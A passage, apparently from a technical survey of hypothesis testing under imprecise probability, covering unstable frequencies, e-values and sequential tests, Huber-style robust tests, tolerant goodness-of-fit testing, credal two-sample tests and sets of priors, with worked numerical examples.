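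If such processes exist, they should leave a trace in the data, most obviously in the relative frequency of an event. For the coin, Walley and Fine's model of repeated trials agrees with the varying case on every event that depends on finitely many tosses. As the number of tosses grows, the lower probability that the frequency of heads lies within any fixed margin of the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 tends to 1.

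The model does not determine whether the frequency settles inside that range. The frequency will almost certainly settle if the coin is fixed, but it will almost certainly keep moving under a suitable sequence of varying coins. The lower probabilities of settling and of not settling therefore both tend to 0. Walley and Fine call instability "favoured" because the lower probability of settling becomes negligible compared with the lower probability of not settling. Favouring in this sense is a much weaker claim than a bound on an error rate.

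A process whose frequencies never settle may still look stable in any sample we can collect. Suppose 1,000 tosses have given 60 per cent heads and the process then switches to the 0.4 coin. The overall frequency takes about 3,000 more tosses to fall to 45 per cent. Fierens and Fine show that the waiting times between such swings must grow at least exponentially.

The frequency also does not reveal the whole set. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, illustrate this with two coins whose chances of heads are 1/3 and 2/3. If the coins alternate, the frequency converges to 1/2. If the 1/3 coin is used for the first half of each stretch from toss 2^m to toss 2^(m+1) − 1, and the 2/3 coin for the second half, the frequency oscillates forever between 4/9 and 1/2. Someone who knew the pattern could profit without limit by betting against a person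 whose odds came from the interval 4/9 to 1/2, since the real chances always lie outside it.

According to *Learning Convex Sets of Probability from Data*, such variation can be detected from the outcomes. In the alternating case, the odd-numbered tosses give one frequency and the even-numbered tosses another. But the statistician has to know how to group the tosses.

Walley and Fine also proposed estimating the lower probability as the smallest relative frequency observed between toss k(n) and toss n, where k(n) grows with n. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes the estimator's success in the same weak sense, as a ratio of lower probabilities that tends to 0. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any choice of k(n), some sequence of members of the set prevents the estimates from converging, but they do not think this makes estimation hopeless.

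### Unstable frequencies without a changing process

A process with varying coins changes over time. Fine and his collaborators wanted to model phenomena that show no sign of changing but whose averages still seem unstable, such as flicker noise in electronic devices. Ordinary probability rules out this combination, because the averages of a stationary process, one whose probabilities are unchanged by a shift in time, converge whenever they are bounded.

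Kumar and Fine (1985), in *Stationary Lower Probabilities and Unstable Averages*, construct a stationary lower probability under which frequencies need not converge. They take all sequences of coins whose average chance of heads keeps swinging between a lower and an upper limit, and define the lower probability of an event as its smallest probability over these sequences. Shifting an event in time does not change its lower probability, and the event that the frequency never converges has lower probability 1.

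However, Kumar and Fine also prove that no such lower probability can be continuous from below on events that depend on finitely many observations. Roughly, this means that when such events grow towards a limit, their lower probabilities need not rise to the lower probability of the limit, so conclusions about finite samples do not carry over to infinite sequences. Continuity is possible only with "undominated" lower probabilities, which no ordinary probability distribution satisfies. These seem unusable for hypothesis testing, because the corresponding credal set is empty and the upper size of a test would have no meaning.

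A sequence can have unstable frequencies and still be independent in Richard von Mises's sense, which requires that choosing a subsequence by looking only at earlier results does not change its long-run behaviour. Papamarcou and Fine (1991) show this in *Unstable Collectives and Envelopes of Probability Measures*, and also show that sets of distributions can model such sequences.

In *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) start from a single infinite sequence instead of random draws. Even if its relative frequencies do not converge, they have cluster points, which are values they come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. These form a set of probabilities, and the largest expectation over the set is an upper expectation of the kind Walley defined. Conversely, for any suitable set of probabilities on finitely many outcomes, the paper constructs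 a sequence whose cluster points form that set. This gives lower probabilities a frequency interpretation, but it does not define a test's size, which is a probability over the samples a process might produce. The 2024 paper reintroduces such a process.

### When more data help

Fröhlich and Williamson describe two situations that start from the same set. In one, we draw balls with replacement from an urn in which between 30 and 40 per cent are black. After 10,000 draws we know the share to within about one percentage point, so the set is much narrower. In the other, each ball comes from a different urn, and we know only that each urn's share is between 30 and 40 per cent. After 10,000 draws we can estimate the average share in the urns used so far, but the next urn may still have any share in the range.

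The same contrast can determine whether a test has any guaranteed power. The earlier problem was to test a fair coin against a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. If the coin is fixed, a test that tosses it 400 times and rejects when the number of heads differs from 200 by at least 21 has size 0.04 and power 0.98.

If each toss may use either coin, no test has guaranteed power above its size, however many tosses we make. Choosing between the two coins at random before each toss gives the same distribution of results as a fair coin, so the earlier argument for one toss applies to any number. Recording something that varies with the coin, such as who tossed it, might help.

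## Sequential tests and e-values for sets of distributions

The tests so far use a number of observations fixed in advance. A statistician may prefer to look at the data as they arrive and stop once they are convincing, but an ordinary test will then reject a true null more often than its level allows. If she tests the null N(0,1) at level 0.05 after every observation and stops at the first rejection, she will eventually reject it with probability 1, even if it is true. A sequential test can instead limit the probability of ever rejecting a true null, however long she continues. When the null is a set of distributions, this limit has to hold for every member, and e-values are a simple way to achieve this.

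### Bets against a set

An e-variable is a nonnegative statistic E whose expectation is at most 1 under every distribution in the null set, and an e-value is its observed value. In credal-set terms, the upper expectation of E is at most 1. We can think of E as the payoff of a ticket that costs 1. The buyer has no expected profit under any distribution in the null set, so a high payoff is evidence against the whole set.

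If E has expectation at most 1, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α, because otherwise those cases alone would raise the expectation above 1 (Markov's inequality). This holds under every distribution in the null hypothesis, so the test that rejects when E is at least 1/α has upper size at most α, and the statistician does not need to find the worst distribution for the rejection region. The upper size of a test φ is an upper expectation, so φ has upper size at most α exactly when φ/α is an e-variable. For a non-randomised test at level 0.05, this e-variable equals 20 when the test rejects and 0 otherwise.

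In the three-outcome example, the ordinary likelihood ratios are 1/6, 1 and 6. Their expectation under the assumed null is 1, but if the 10 per cent contamination always produces c, it rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. The product over ten observations then has expectation 1.5¹⁰, about 58. The clipped ratios 0.35, 1 and 2.84 have expectation 0.80 under the assumed null and exactly 1 under the worst-case distribution Q0.

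Saha and Ramdas prove that this works for every least favourable pair. For any P in the null set, the size inequality gives

E_P[s] = ∫ P(s > t) dt ≤ ∫ Q0(s > t) dt = E_Q0[s] ≤ 1,

where s is the likelihood ratio of the pair and the integrals run over all t ≥ 0.

### Looking after every observation

Suppose the statistician starts with 1 and stakes all her wealth on a new ticket before each observation. Each ticket costs 1 and, under every distribution the null allows, has expected payoff at most 1 given the earlier observations. Her wealth after n observations is the product of the n payoffs. It is a test supermartingale, meaning that it starts at 1, is never negative, and is not expected to grow at any step if the null is true. By Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability under the null that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If she stops playing when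 her wealth first reaches 1/α, her expected wealth still cannot exceed 1, so the bound follows from Markov's inequality.

For the null that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the alternative 0.7, a ticket can pay 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 on heads and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 on tails. Its expected payoff is 1 for the 0.6 coin and less for every other coin in the range. After 50 tosses, the wealth is at least 20, enough to reject at level 0.05, if there are 40 or more heads. The fixed-sample test at the same level needs only 37, so allowing early looks reduces power at any fixed sample size. The tester may, however, reject after 24 heads and 2 tails, or continue past 50 tosses if the evidence is not yet strong enough.

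### Huber's sequential test

Huber's sequential test multiplies the clipped ratios until the product reaches an upper limit, where it rejects the null, or a lower limit, where it accepts the null. It is a robust version of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which uses ordinary ratios. Huber proved that Q0 and Q1 remain the worst cases for the two error probabilities. Under the same coupling as for a fixed sample, replacing null observations with draws from Q0 cannot delay the product's reaching the upper limit or make it reach the lower limit sooner, so a false rejection cannot become less likely.

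Ville's inequality gives a rule for setting the limits at a chosen level, which Huber did not provide. An upper limit of 1/α keeps the probability of a false rejection at or below α. The inverted ratio q0/q1 is an e-variable for the alternative set, so a lower limit of β keeps the probability of a miss at or below β. With α = β = 0.05, the limits are 20 and 0.05. These limits are slightly stricter than necessary, because the product usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

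The coupling does not identify the worst case for the expected number of observations, because larger ratios speed up rejection but delay acceptance. Saha and Ramdas report that P. X. Quang studied this problem in 1985 for two hypotheses that approach each other as the contamination shrinks. In that limit, the expected sample size is also largest at Huber's pair, and Huber's test is minimax.

A sequential test can take longest when the truth lies between the hypotheses. Suppose we test N(0,1) against N(1,1) with both error probabilities equal to 0.001. Wald's test needs about 14 observations on average if either hypothesis is true, but about 48 if the data come from N(0.5,1), where the log likelihood ratio has mean zero. A fixed-sample test with the same error probabilities needs only 39. Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss therefore asked in 1957 which test has the smallest worst-case expected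 sample size for given error probabilities. Augustin has studied Kiefer–Weiss tests for interval probability.

### Growth rates and adaptive contamination

Saha and Ramdas drop the lower limit and stop only to reject. Under the null, their test has probability at least 1 − α of never stopping. Under the alternative, it should stop with probability 1, so such tests are called power-one tests and are compared by how quickly they reject. Wealth is a product of payoffs, so its logarithm is a sum, and the expected log payoff per observation is the growth rate. With a growth rate of 0.5, wealth takes about (ln 20)/0.5 ≈ 6 observations to reach 20.

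The clipped ratio has the highest guaranteed growth rate of any e-variable. By the power inequality, the expectation of ln s is lowest at Q1, where it equals the relative entropy of Q1 from Q0. No e-variable E can grow faster under Q1, because

E_Q1[ln(E·q0/q1)] ≤ ln E_Q1[E·q0/q1] ≤ ln E_Q0[E] ≤ 0.

*Optimal e-variables under constraints* (2026) also treats these ratios as the solution for composite hypotheses when a least favourable pair exists. The same pair solves the problem for some criteria that penalise small payoffs more heavily than the logarithm does. Under one of them, the optimal e-variable is the square root of s, rescaled to have expectation 1 under Q0. The payoffs in the three-outcome example become 0.65, 1.10 and 1.85.

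All this remains valid under adaptive contamination, because the expected payoff given the earlier observations is still at most 1. The guaranteed growth rate still holds for the same reason, provided every conditional distribution stays in the alternative set. Only ε must be fixed in advance.

For contaminated intervals of normal means, Augustin uses a shortcut that puts neighbourhoods only around the least favourable pair. Saha and Ramdas also prove that this shortcut works for one-sided and two-sided sequential tests.

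### When the alternative has to be learned

If the alternative is a set without a least favourable pair, the statistician can estimate it from the earlier observations. Before each new observation, Saha and Ramdas make a robust estimate of the alternative, compute Huber's clipping limits c' and c'' for it, and clip the likelihood ratio against the null distribution P0. The resulting ratio s need not be an e-variable for the total variation ball around P0. They therefore divide it by

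E_P0[s] + (c'' − c')ε.

A distribution within ε of P0 in total variation can raise the expectation of a quantity between c' and c'' by at most (c'' − c')ε, so the quotient has expectation at most 1 under every such distribution. When c' is not below c'', the test does not bet, so the payoff is 1. A bad estimate of the alternative cannot increase the test's upper size, though it can slow the test down.

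For N(0,1) against N(1,1) with ε = 0.05, the divisor is 0.916 + 0.110 = 1.026. If we knew the alternative and used this divisor anyway, the guaranteed growth rate under contamination would fall from 0.256 to 0.230. This reduction is small, and the divisor is needed because clipping limits designed for contamination are slightly too wide for the larger total variation ball.

The general guarantee is weaker. If the estimate converges to some member of the alternative, the growth rate is at least the relative entropy between the two least favourable distributions, minus 2ε·ln(c''/c') and minus ln(1 + 2(c'' − c')ε). For the two normals:

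| ε | Growth rate of Huber's clipped ratio | Lower bound for the learned test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.256 | below 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.415 | 0.263 |
| 0.001 | 0.484 | 0.455 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At 5 per cent contamination, the bound does not guarantee growth. As ε falls to 0, both columns approach 0.5, which is the relative entropy of N(1,1) from N(0,1) and the best possible growth rate without contamination. Saha and Ramdas could not prove this convergence for every estimated alternative, but it holds for families such as the normal distributions if the estimator's worst-case bias goes to 0 as ε does.

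### The numeraire and the reverse information projection

A null set without a least favourable member raises a different problem, because it is not clear what to put in the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose the alternative is a single distribution Q. Martin Larsson, Aaditya Ramdas and Johannes Ruf proved that there is always an e-variable B* such that

E_Q[B/B*] ≤ 1 for every other e-variable B.

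They call B* the numeraire, a term from finance for the asset in which other prices are measured. No other ticket has an expected profit under Q when measured in units of B*, so by Jensen's inequality none has a higher expected logarithm. The numeraire exists for any set of null distributions and is unique under Q. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that the numeraire always dominates universal inference, the split-sample approach that Kaido and Zhang adapted to incomplete models, but can be harder to compute.

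Dividing the density of Q by B* gives the density of the reverse information projection of Q onto the null. This projection is the point of the null closest to Q in relative entropy if the null is convex, its members have densities with respect to one common measure, and some member has finite relative entropy from Q. It may be a limit of distributions in the null, with total probability below 1.

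The supplier in the earlier example has two machines, with grade probabilities (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) for A and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) for B, and the rival has (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The mixture closest to the rival in relative entropy is 34 per cent A and 66 per cent B, with probabilities (0.232, 0.237, 0.532). The numeraire therefore equals 2.16 on grade 1, 1.27 on grade 2 and 0.38 on grade 3. Its expectation is 1 under each machine and therefore under every mixture. We can multiply these values over many items, even if the proportion from each machine keeps changing.

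For this to work, the null may have to include mixtures that the original hypothesis leaves out. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) gives an example where one null distribution always produces a, the other always produces b, and the alternative produces each with probability 1/2. An e-variable can be at most 1 on either outcome, so the best one always equals 1. This is the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the equal mixture of the two null distributions, which is not in the null set itself. The paper also proves a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma for measures of an e-variable's quality other than its expected logarithm, in which a single member of such an enlarged null again represents the whole set.

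To make the numeraire robust, Saha and Ramdas clip it and divide the result by the sum of (c'' − c')ε and the largest expectation of the clipped ratio over the uncontaminated null. Finding this maximum may require a numerical search over a grid of parameter values. The error guarantee holds for any null, provided the search does not underestimate the maximum. Saha and Ramdas show, under further conditions, that the test's growth rate approaches the best uncontaminated rate as ε falls to 0, but they have not established whether the test is optimal for a fixed ε.

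### Everything outside the ball

A test built for the least favourable alternative can be slow when the true distribution is easier to detect. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, also by Saha and Ramdas, therefore takes the alternative to be every distribution outside the null. The null is a total variation ball of radius ε0 around a distribution P that gives each of d categories positive probability.

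Some alternatives are arbitrarily close to the ball, so no test with a fixed number of observations has guaranteed power above α. A sequential test can still reject with probability 1 under each alternative, because it can take as many observations as that alternative requires. The best growth rate against an alternative S is Γ(S), the smallest relative entropy of S from any member of the ball. A test that rejects with probability 1 under S needs at least ln(1/α)/Γ(S) observations on average under S.

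If we knew that the true distribution was U, outside the ball and with positive probability on every category, the best payoff for category i would be the ratio U_i/P_i, clipped to lie between a(U) and b(U). These limits solve

Σ max(a·P_i − U_i, 0) = a·ε0 and Σ max(U_i − b·P_i, 0) = b·ε0.

The equations describe the member of the ball closest to U. It is P with exactly ε0 of probability moved from the categories that are rarest under U, relative to P, to those that are relatively most common. Huber's test for total variation balls moves probability under both hypotheses, but here U stays fixed.

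In the paper's simulation, P gives each of four categories probability 0.25, ε0 is 0.05, and the data come from S = (0.37, 0.08, 0.30, 0.25). The closest null distribution is (0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25), and the limits are a = 0.4 and b = 1.233. The payoffs for the four categories are 1.233, 0.4, 1.2 and 1, and their growth rate is 0.059.

The benchmark is a test built for a different alternative ball, also of radius 0.05, around (0.37, 0.13, 0.25, 0.25). The least favourable alternative in that ball is (0.32, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), so the payoffs are 1.067, 0.9, 1 and 1. Although S belongs to the ball, the growth rate under S is only 0.0155. The test makes small bets on the first two categories and none on the third, where S differs from P.

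### Learning the true distribution

S is unknown in practice, so before each observation the test estimates U by adding 1 to each category's count and dividing by the total. If the estimate lies inside the null ball, the payoff for the next observation is 1. Otherwise the test computes a(U) and b(U) and uses them to set the payoff. Each payoff is an e-variable whatever the estimate, so the wealth is a test supermartingale. The paper proves this for independent observations from one member of the ball, but the same argument holds when the distribution changes adaptively within the ball.

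| Test, at level 0.05 | Mean observations before rejection |
|---|---|
| Knows S | 52.7 |
| Learns from the data | 98.1 |
| Least favourable pair | 195.3 |

These means come from 10,000 simulated samples. The learned test takes half as long as the test based on the least favourable pair, even though it does not use the centre of the alternative ball. Learning helps here because S lies far from the least favourable alternative. If the data came from that alternative, (0.32, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), the least favourable test would have the best possible growth rate, 0.0017, and would need roughly 1,800 observations. Learning the distribution first could not improve on that rate.

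The paper bounds the cost of learning for every possible data sequence. After n observations, the log wealth falls short of that of the best single e-variable, chosen in hindsight, by at most

ln C(n + d − 1, d − 1),

where C(n + d − 1, d − 1) is the number of ways to distribute n observations among d categories. Adding 1 to each count amounts to treating all these possible sets of counts as equally likely beforehand, so the cost is at most the logarithm of their number.

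This shortfall, called the regret, grows like (d − 1)·ln n, while the log wealth of the best e-variable grows linearly in n. In the simulation's setting with four categories, the bound on the regret after 100 observations is 12.1, while a test built with knowledge of S would have an expected log wealth of 5.9. After 500 observations, the bound is 16.9 and the expected log wealth is 29.5. The bound is therefore useless at the point where the learned test typically rejects, and is mainly useful for long samples.

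### Small levels and nearby alternatives

For a fixed S with positive probability on every category, the ratio of the learned test's expected stopping time to the minimum, ln(1/α)/Γ(S), tends to 1 as α falls to 0. The evidence lost to learning is then small compared with the evidence the test must collect. The simulation shows that this loss is not relatively small at level 0.05.

The problem is different when α is fixed and the alternative is close to the null ball. Let Δ be the total variation distance from S to P minus ε0, which is how far S lies outside the ball. For a given P and ε0, Γ(S) is of order Δ², so halving Δ roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. The test must also adapt to Δ, which is unknown.

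*Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* adds a second process for this case. It uses the first m observations to find the event A, the set of categories more common in the sample than under P. During the next m observations it bets that the probability of A is above P(A) + ε0, the largest value the null allows. The size of the bet depends on the estimated excess, and the process does not bet if there is no excess. It repeats this for m = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with part of the initial capital set aside for each block, and keeps the winnings from every block.

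For a fixed P, ε0 and d, the expected stopping time is at most a constant times

(d + ln(1/α) + ln ln(1/Γ(S)))/Γ(S)

when Γ(S) is small. The double logarithm is the price of not knowing the scale of the violation, and no test with power one against every alternative can avoid it entirely. To get both results at once, the statistician puts half the capital in each process. This preserves the limit for small α and adds at most ln 2 to the bound on the expected regret.

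The explicit formulas need a finite number of categories, and the regret bound grows with that number, so neither covers the contaminated normals of Huber's example. The stopping-time results also assume independent observations from one fixed S. According to the paper, the statistical arguments should extend to contamination and f-divergence neighbourhoods on finite sets, but the clipping equations and the fast algorithm for solving them are specific to total variation balls.

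Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove a more general existence result. According to *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, they show that tests with power one against every distribution outside the null exist under broad conditions, which total variation balls satisfy. However, the constructions are far from practical and have no regret bounds or guarantees on stopping times.

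## Testing whether the data fit any member of a set

A sequential test of a ball against everything outside it can take as many observations as a nearby alternative requires. A fixed-sample test needs a gap between the two hypotheses. In tolerant testing, the null contains every distribution within ε0 of a reference distribution P0, and the alternative contains every distribution at least ε1 away, where ε1 is larger than ε0. The error guarantees do not cover the distributions in between. When ε0 = 0, this is an ordinary goodness-of-fit test of whether the data come from P0.

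For a given sample size, α and β, the critical separation is the smallest gap ε1 − ε0 at which some test of upper size α has guaranteed power of at least 1 − β. Kania and colleagues calculate how this separation grows with ε0.

### Alternatives on every side

Huber's method of testing one distribution from each hypothesis fails here because the alternative surrounds the null. The main example in Kania and colleagues is the Gaussian sequence model, which has d unknown means and one normal observation of each, with variance 1/n. Each observation could be the average of n measurements with variance 1. The ℓ1 norm of the means, which is the sum of their absolute values, is at most ε0 under the null and at least ε1 under the alternative.

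We measure in units of 1/√n, the standard deviation of each observation, and take d = 10,000. Suppose every mean is 0.1, so their absolute values add up to 1,000. If we knew this, we could add up the observations. Their sum would on average be 10 of its own standard deviations above zero, and we would almost always reject the null that all the means are zero. The same test would almost never reject if every mean were −0.1. Every other pattern of signs gives another alternative with the same total absolute value.

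As in the earlier example of two unfair coins, a test's guaranteed power cannot exceed its power against a mixture of the alternatives. Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose the sign of each mean. A bound in the paper implies that the total variation distance between the resulting mixture and the null is at most 0.40, so no test at level 0.05 has guaranteed power above 0.45, although we could easily detect any one pattern of signs if we knew it. If the means are 0.05 or −0.05, the limit on power falls to 0.14.

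### Squares and absolute values

The classical chi-squared test rejects when the sum of the squared observations is large. Another test uses the sum of their absolute values. With 10,000 means and ε0 = 0, the chi-squared test at level 0.05 has guaranteed power of about 0.87 against all alternatives in which the absolute values of the means sum to at least 2,000, and the absolute-value test has about 0.83. Both tests have the least power when every mean is 0.2 or −0.2.

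The tests differ sharply once the null allows small deviations. Let ε0 be 20, still in units of 1/√n, so that the null includes the case in which one mean is 20 and the others are 0. The distribution of the chi-squared statistic depends only on the sum of the squared means, which is 400 both in this case and when all 10,000 means are 0.2. A chi-squared test with upper size 0.05 therefore rejects the second case with probability at most 0.05, even though its means sum to 2,000 rather than 20.

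A single mean of 20 raises the expected sum of absolute values by only 19, while 10,000 means of 0.2 raise it by 159. The sum has a standard deviation of about 60. After we raise the cutoff to allow for the larger null, the guaranteed power is still about 0.75.

Kania and colleagues show that this pattern is general. The chi-squared test keeps its power, up to constants, only while ε0 is at most of order d^(1/4)/√n. The test with absolute values keeps it up to order d^(1/2)/√n, and no test can do better. For d = 10,000, these limits are 10/√n and 100/√n. Yuri Ingster had already found the larger limit in 2001. Statisticians usually prefer squares because the absolute value has a corner at zero, which complicates the theory.

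### Three regimes

Write λ for √n·ε0, the tolerance in units of 1/√n. Ignoring constants and powers of ln d, the critical separation takes three forms:

| Regime | Tolerance λ | Critical separation × √n | For d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tolerance | up to √d | d^(3/4) | 1,000 for λ up to 100 |
| Interpolation | from √d to d | √(dλ) | 2,000 at λ = 400 |
| Functional estimation | about d | d | 10,000 at λ = 10,000 |

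The formulas follow from how the sum of absolute values behaves. A small mean θ raises the expected absolute value of its observation by about 0.4θ², so an alternative with total Λ divided equally among d means raises the statistic by about 0.4Λ²/d. The statistic's random variation is of order √d, so the increase exceeds it only when Λ is at least of order d^(3/4).

The null raises the statistic most, by close to λ, when a single mean accounts for the whole total. While λ is below √d, this rise is smaller than the random variation, so the tolerance does not change the order of magnitude of the gap the test requires. When λ is above √d, the alternative must raise the statistic more than the null can, which requires Λ to be of order √(dλ). In this middle regime, increasing the tolerance also widens the required gap.

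When λ reaches d, testing is as hard as estimating the total of the absolute means, so one can estimate the total and reject if the estimate exceeds ε0 by more than the estimation error. For smaller tolerances this method wastes power, because a test can detect a nonzero total with much less data than an accurate estimate requires.

Proving that no test does better in the estimation regime requires a mixture under each hypothesis. We draw each mean at random from one distribution under the null and from another under the alternative. If the two distributions have the same average, average square and so on up to a high enough power, and the means stay close to zero, the noise makes the two kinds of data almost impossible to tell apart. The average absolute value can still differ between the two distributions, by up to twice the error of the best approximation of |x| by a polynomial of that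 degree. This error shrinks slowly as the degree rises, again because of the corner at zero.

The middle regime disappears if we measure the deviations by the square root of their sum of squares, whose square has no such corner. The free tolerance then extends to the precision of estimation, of order d^(1/4)/√n, and the chi-squared test is optimal there. The criticism of the chi-squared test therefore depends on the distance, and it applies when the null limits the total size of the deviations but allows some of them to be large.

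### Counts in categories

Similar regimes exist for discrete data. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, study n observations that fall into d categories. They measure distance by the sum of the absolute differences between the category probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. Up to constants and a factor of ln d, the number of observations needed is

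√d/ε1² + d · max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε0/ε1².

For d = 10,000 and ε1 = 0.2, the larger of the two terms is:

| Tolerance ε0 | Observations, constants aside |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 |
| 0.04 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 62,500 |

The tolerance of 0.01 does not increase the required sample size. Earlier tests could guarantee this only for tolerances up to ε1/√d, which is 0.002 here. Canonne and colleagues were surprised that the increase in sample size depends on ε0/ε1² rather than ε0/ε1.

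The test is a modified chi-squared test. For each category, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, corrects for random variation and divides by a scaling factor. This factor comes from a separate part of the data and grows with the apparent difference in that category. A large discrepancy therefore counts roughly in proportion to its size instead of its square, much as in a sum of absolute differences. The test does not use ε0, so the statistician can fix ε1 and collect more data to increase the tolerance.

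For continuous data, Kania and colleagues have to assume that densities under the alternative differ smoothly from the reference density. Without this assumption, no number of observations is enough to distinguish the hypotheses. If the difference has roughly one derivative, 10,000 observations allow a free tolerance of about 0.01 and a critical separation of about 0.025, again leaving out constants. Smoother differences are easier to detect, but the free tolerance stays at 1/√n.

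### New physics or a faulty simulator

In the particle-physics example, physicists sort collision events into bins and compare the counts with the simulated predictions of the Standard Model. The inputs to the simulation carry errors of their own, which physicists call systematic uncertainties. Suppose they trust the simulated distribution to within a total variation distance of r. The null is then a ball of radius r. According to Kania and colleagues, the smallest detectable distance from this ball is of order

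max( d^(1/4)/√n, d^(1/4)·√r/n^(1/4) )

as long as r is at most of order √(d/n).

With a million events in 10,000 bins, the first term is 0.01. A simulation error of up to 0.001 does not increase the detectable distance, but an error of 0.01 raises it to about 0.03. Physicists with a negligible simulation error need four times as many events to halve the detectable distance. Those with an error of 0.01 need sixteen times as many, or they can reduce the simulation error by a factor of four instead.

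The radius r is often unknown. Kania and colleagues suggest testing balls of increasing radius and reporting the largest radius at which the test still rejects, which they call the tolerance factor. Suppose the reference is a fair coin and 1,000 tosses give 560 heads. The ordinary p-value is 0.0002. At level 0.05, the test also rejects the set of all chances of heads within about 0.033 of one half, but no wider set. The conclusion that the coin differs from the reference would therefore still hold if the reference were off by about 3 percentage points. Under mild conditions, the tolerance factor is a lower confidence bound on the distance between the true distribution and the reference.

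With enough data, any flaw in the simulator will lead physicists to reject the point null. Rejecting the ball establishes that the discrepancy is larger than ε0. That rejection is evidence of new physics only if ε0 is at least as large as the simulator's error, which physicists cannot determine from the collision data.

To show that the true distribution is close to the reference, the statistician has to make a large distance between them the null hypothesis, as in trials meant to show that two drugs have similar effects. Kania and colleagues prove that, when one of the two distributions is known, swapping the hypotheses in this way leaves the critical separation unchanged up to constants.

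### Comparing credal sets

When the null set is a general class of distributions rather than a ball around a reference, Kania and colleagues describe a practical strategy. Half of the data is used to choose the member that fits best, and the other half to test that member, with a tolerance that covers the error in choosing it. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* also splits the data but handles that error differently. Each of its credal sets consists of all mixtures of a few distributions, which are known only through a sample from each.

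The paper covers four null hypotheses:

- One distribution belongs to a credal set.
- One credal set lies inside another.
- Two credal sets are equal.
- Two credal sets overlap, so that they have at least one distribution in common.

The supplier's two machines fill orders in an unknown proportion. Given samples from each machine and an unlabelled delivery, the statistician can test whether some proportion explains the delivery. If a rival also has two machines, she can test whether the two suppliers could produce deliveries with the same distribution.

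The test statistic is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel-based distance introduced earlier. To test membership, the statistician uses part of the data to find the mixing weights that bring the mixture closest to the unlabelled sample. She then uses those weights to draw a new sample from the remaining machine samples and compares it with the rest of the unlabelled sample. She sets the cutoff with a permutation test, in which she pools the two samples, randomly reassigns the points between them many times and checks how often the resulting discrepancy is at least as large as the observed one. The overlap test is the same except that she estimates weights for both sets.

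Error in the estimated weights can cause false rejections. Suppose the set consists of all mixtures of two coins with known chances of heads 0.4 and 0.6, and the unlabelled tosses come from a fair coin. The statistician estimates the mixture from half of the tosses, then compares the other half with an equally large sample from the estimated mixture. The difference between the two frequencies has 1.5 times the variance that the permutation test allows for, so a test with a nominal level of 0.05 rejects about 11 per cent of the time, however many tosses there are. If she uses nine tenths of the data for estimation, the rejection rate falls to 5.6 per cent.

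The solution is to shrink the share of data used for testing as the sample grows, so that the error in the weights becomes too small for the test to detect. The test's size then tends to α, but there is no exact guarantee at a given sample size. In the paper's simulations, a fixed split kept producing too many false rejections, whereas with a shrinking share the rejection rate approached the nominal level. The shrinking share reduces power because fewer observations remain for the comparison.

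Membership tests are enough to test whether one set lies inside another. If each set consists of all mixtures of its generating distributions, the first lies inside the second exactly when the second contains every distribution that generates the first. The statistician therefore runs one membership test for each of those distributions and corrects for the number of tests. To test whether the sets are equal, she does this in both directions.

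These tests need a reasonably large sample from each distribution, which is not always available. For example, a set of forecasts may change from case to case, with only one outcome for each. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens et al., 2025) instead tests whether some mixture of the forecasts is calibrated, meaning roughly that events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. The mixture weights may differ between cases, since different forecasters may do better in different situations.

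Rejecting each of the four nulls supports a different conclusion. If a test rejects an equal mixture of the supplier's two machines, the delivery may still be a mixture in another proportion. If it rejects membership, no proportion accounts for the delivery. Rejecting equality between two suppliers shows that one of them could produce a distribution the other could not, but their actual deliveries may still have the same distribution. Only rejecting overlap shows that the deliveries differ whatever proportions the two suppliers use.

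## Tests from sets of prior distributions

The supplier's unknown proportions are weights on two machines, each with an exact distribution. Bayesian statisticians put similar weights, called a prior distribution, on hypotheses and use Bayes' rule to combine them with the likelihood of the data to get a posterior distribution. A statistician who cannot justify a single prior can use a set of priors, called a credal set, keep the exact likelihood for each parameter value, and update every prior in the set.

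### Updating every prior

In the test of N(0,1) against N(1,1), let p be the prior probability of the null and λ the likelihood ratio. The posterior probability of the null is

p / (p + (1 − p)λ).

Suppose p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An observation of 2 has λ = 4.48, so the posterior probability of the null is 0.13 if p = 0.4 and 0.25 if p = 0.6. The larger value is the posterior upper probability of the null. The corresponding test rejects when this upper probability is at most α, which means that the posterior probability of the null is at most α under every prior in the set. With α = 0.05, rejection requires a likelihood ratio of at least 28.5.

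The α in this rule limits a posterior probability but does not necessarily limit the upper size. A statistician whose only prior gives the null probability 0.1 rejects at α = 0.05 whenever x exceeds 1.25, so she rejects a true null 11 per cent of the time. Enlarging the set of priors makes the test more cautious, but the set can be too large. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior upper probability of the null is 1 whatever the data, and the test never rejects.

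### The likelihood principle

Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, looked for sets of priors between these extremes. The likelihood principle holds that conclusions should depend on the data and the sampling model only through the likelihood function, and that multiplying this function by a constant should not change those conclusions.

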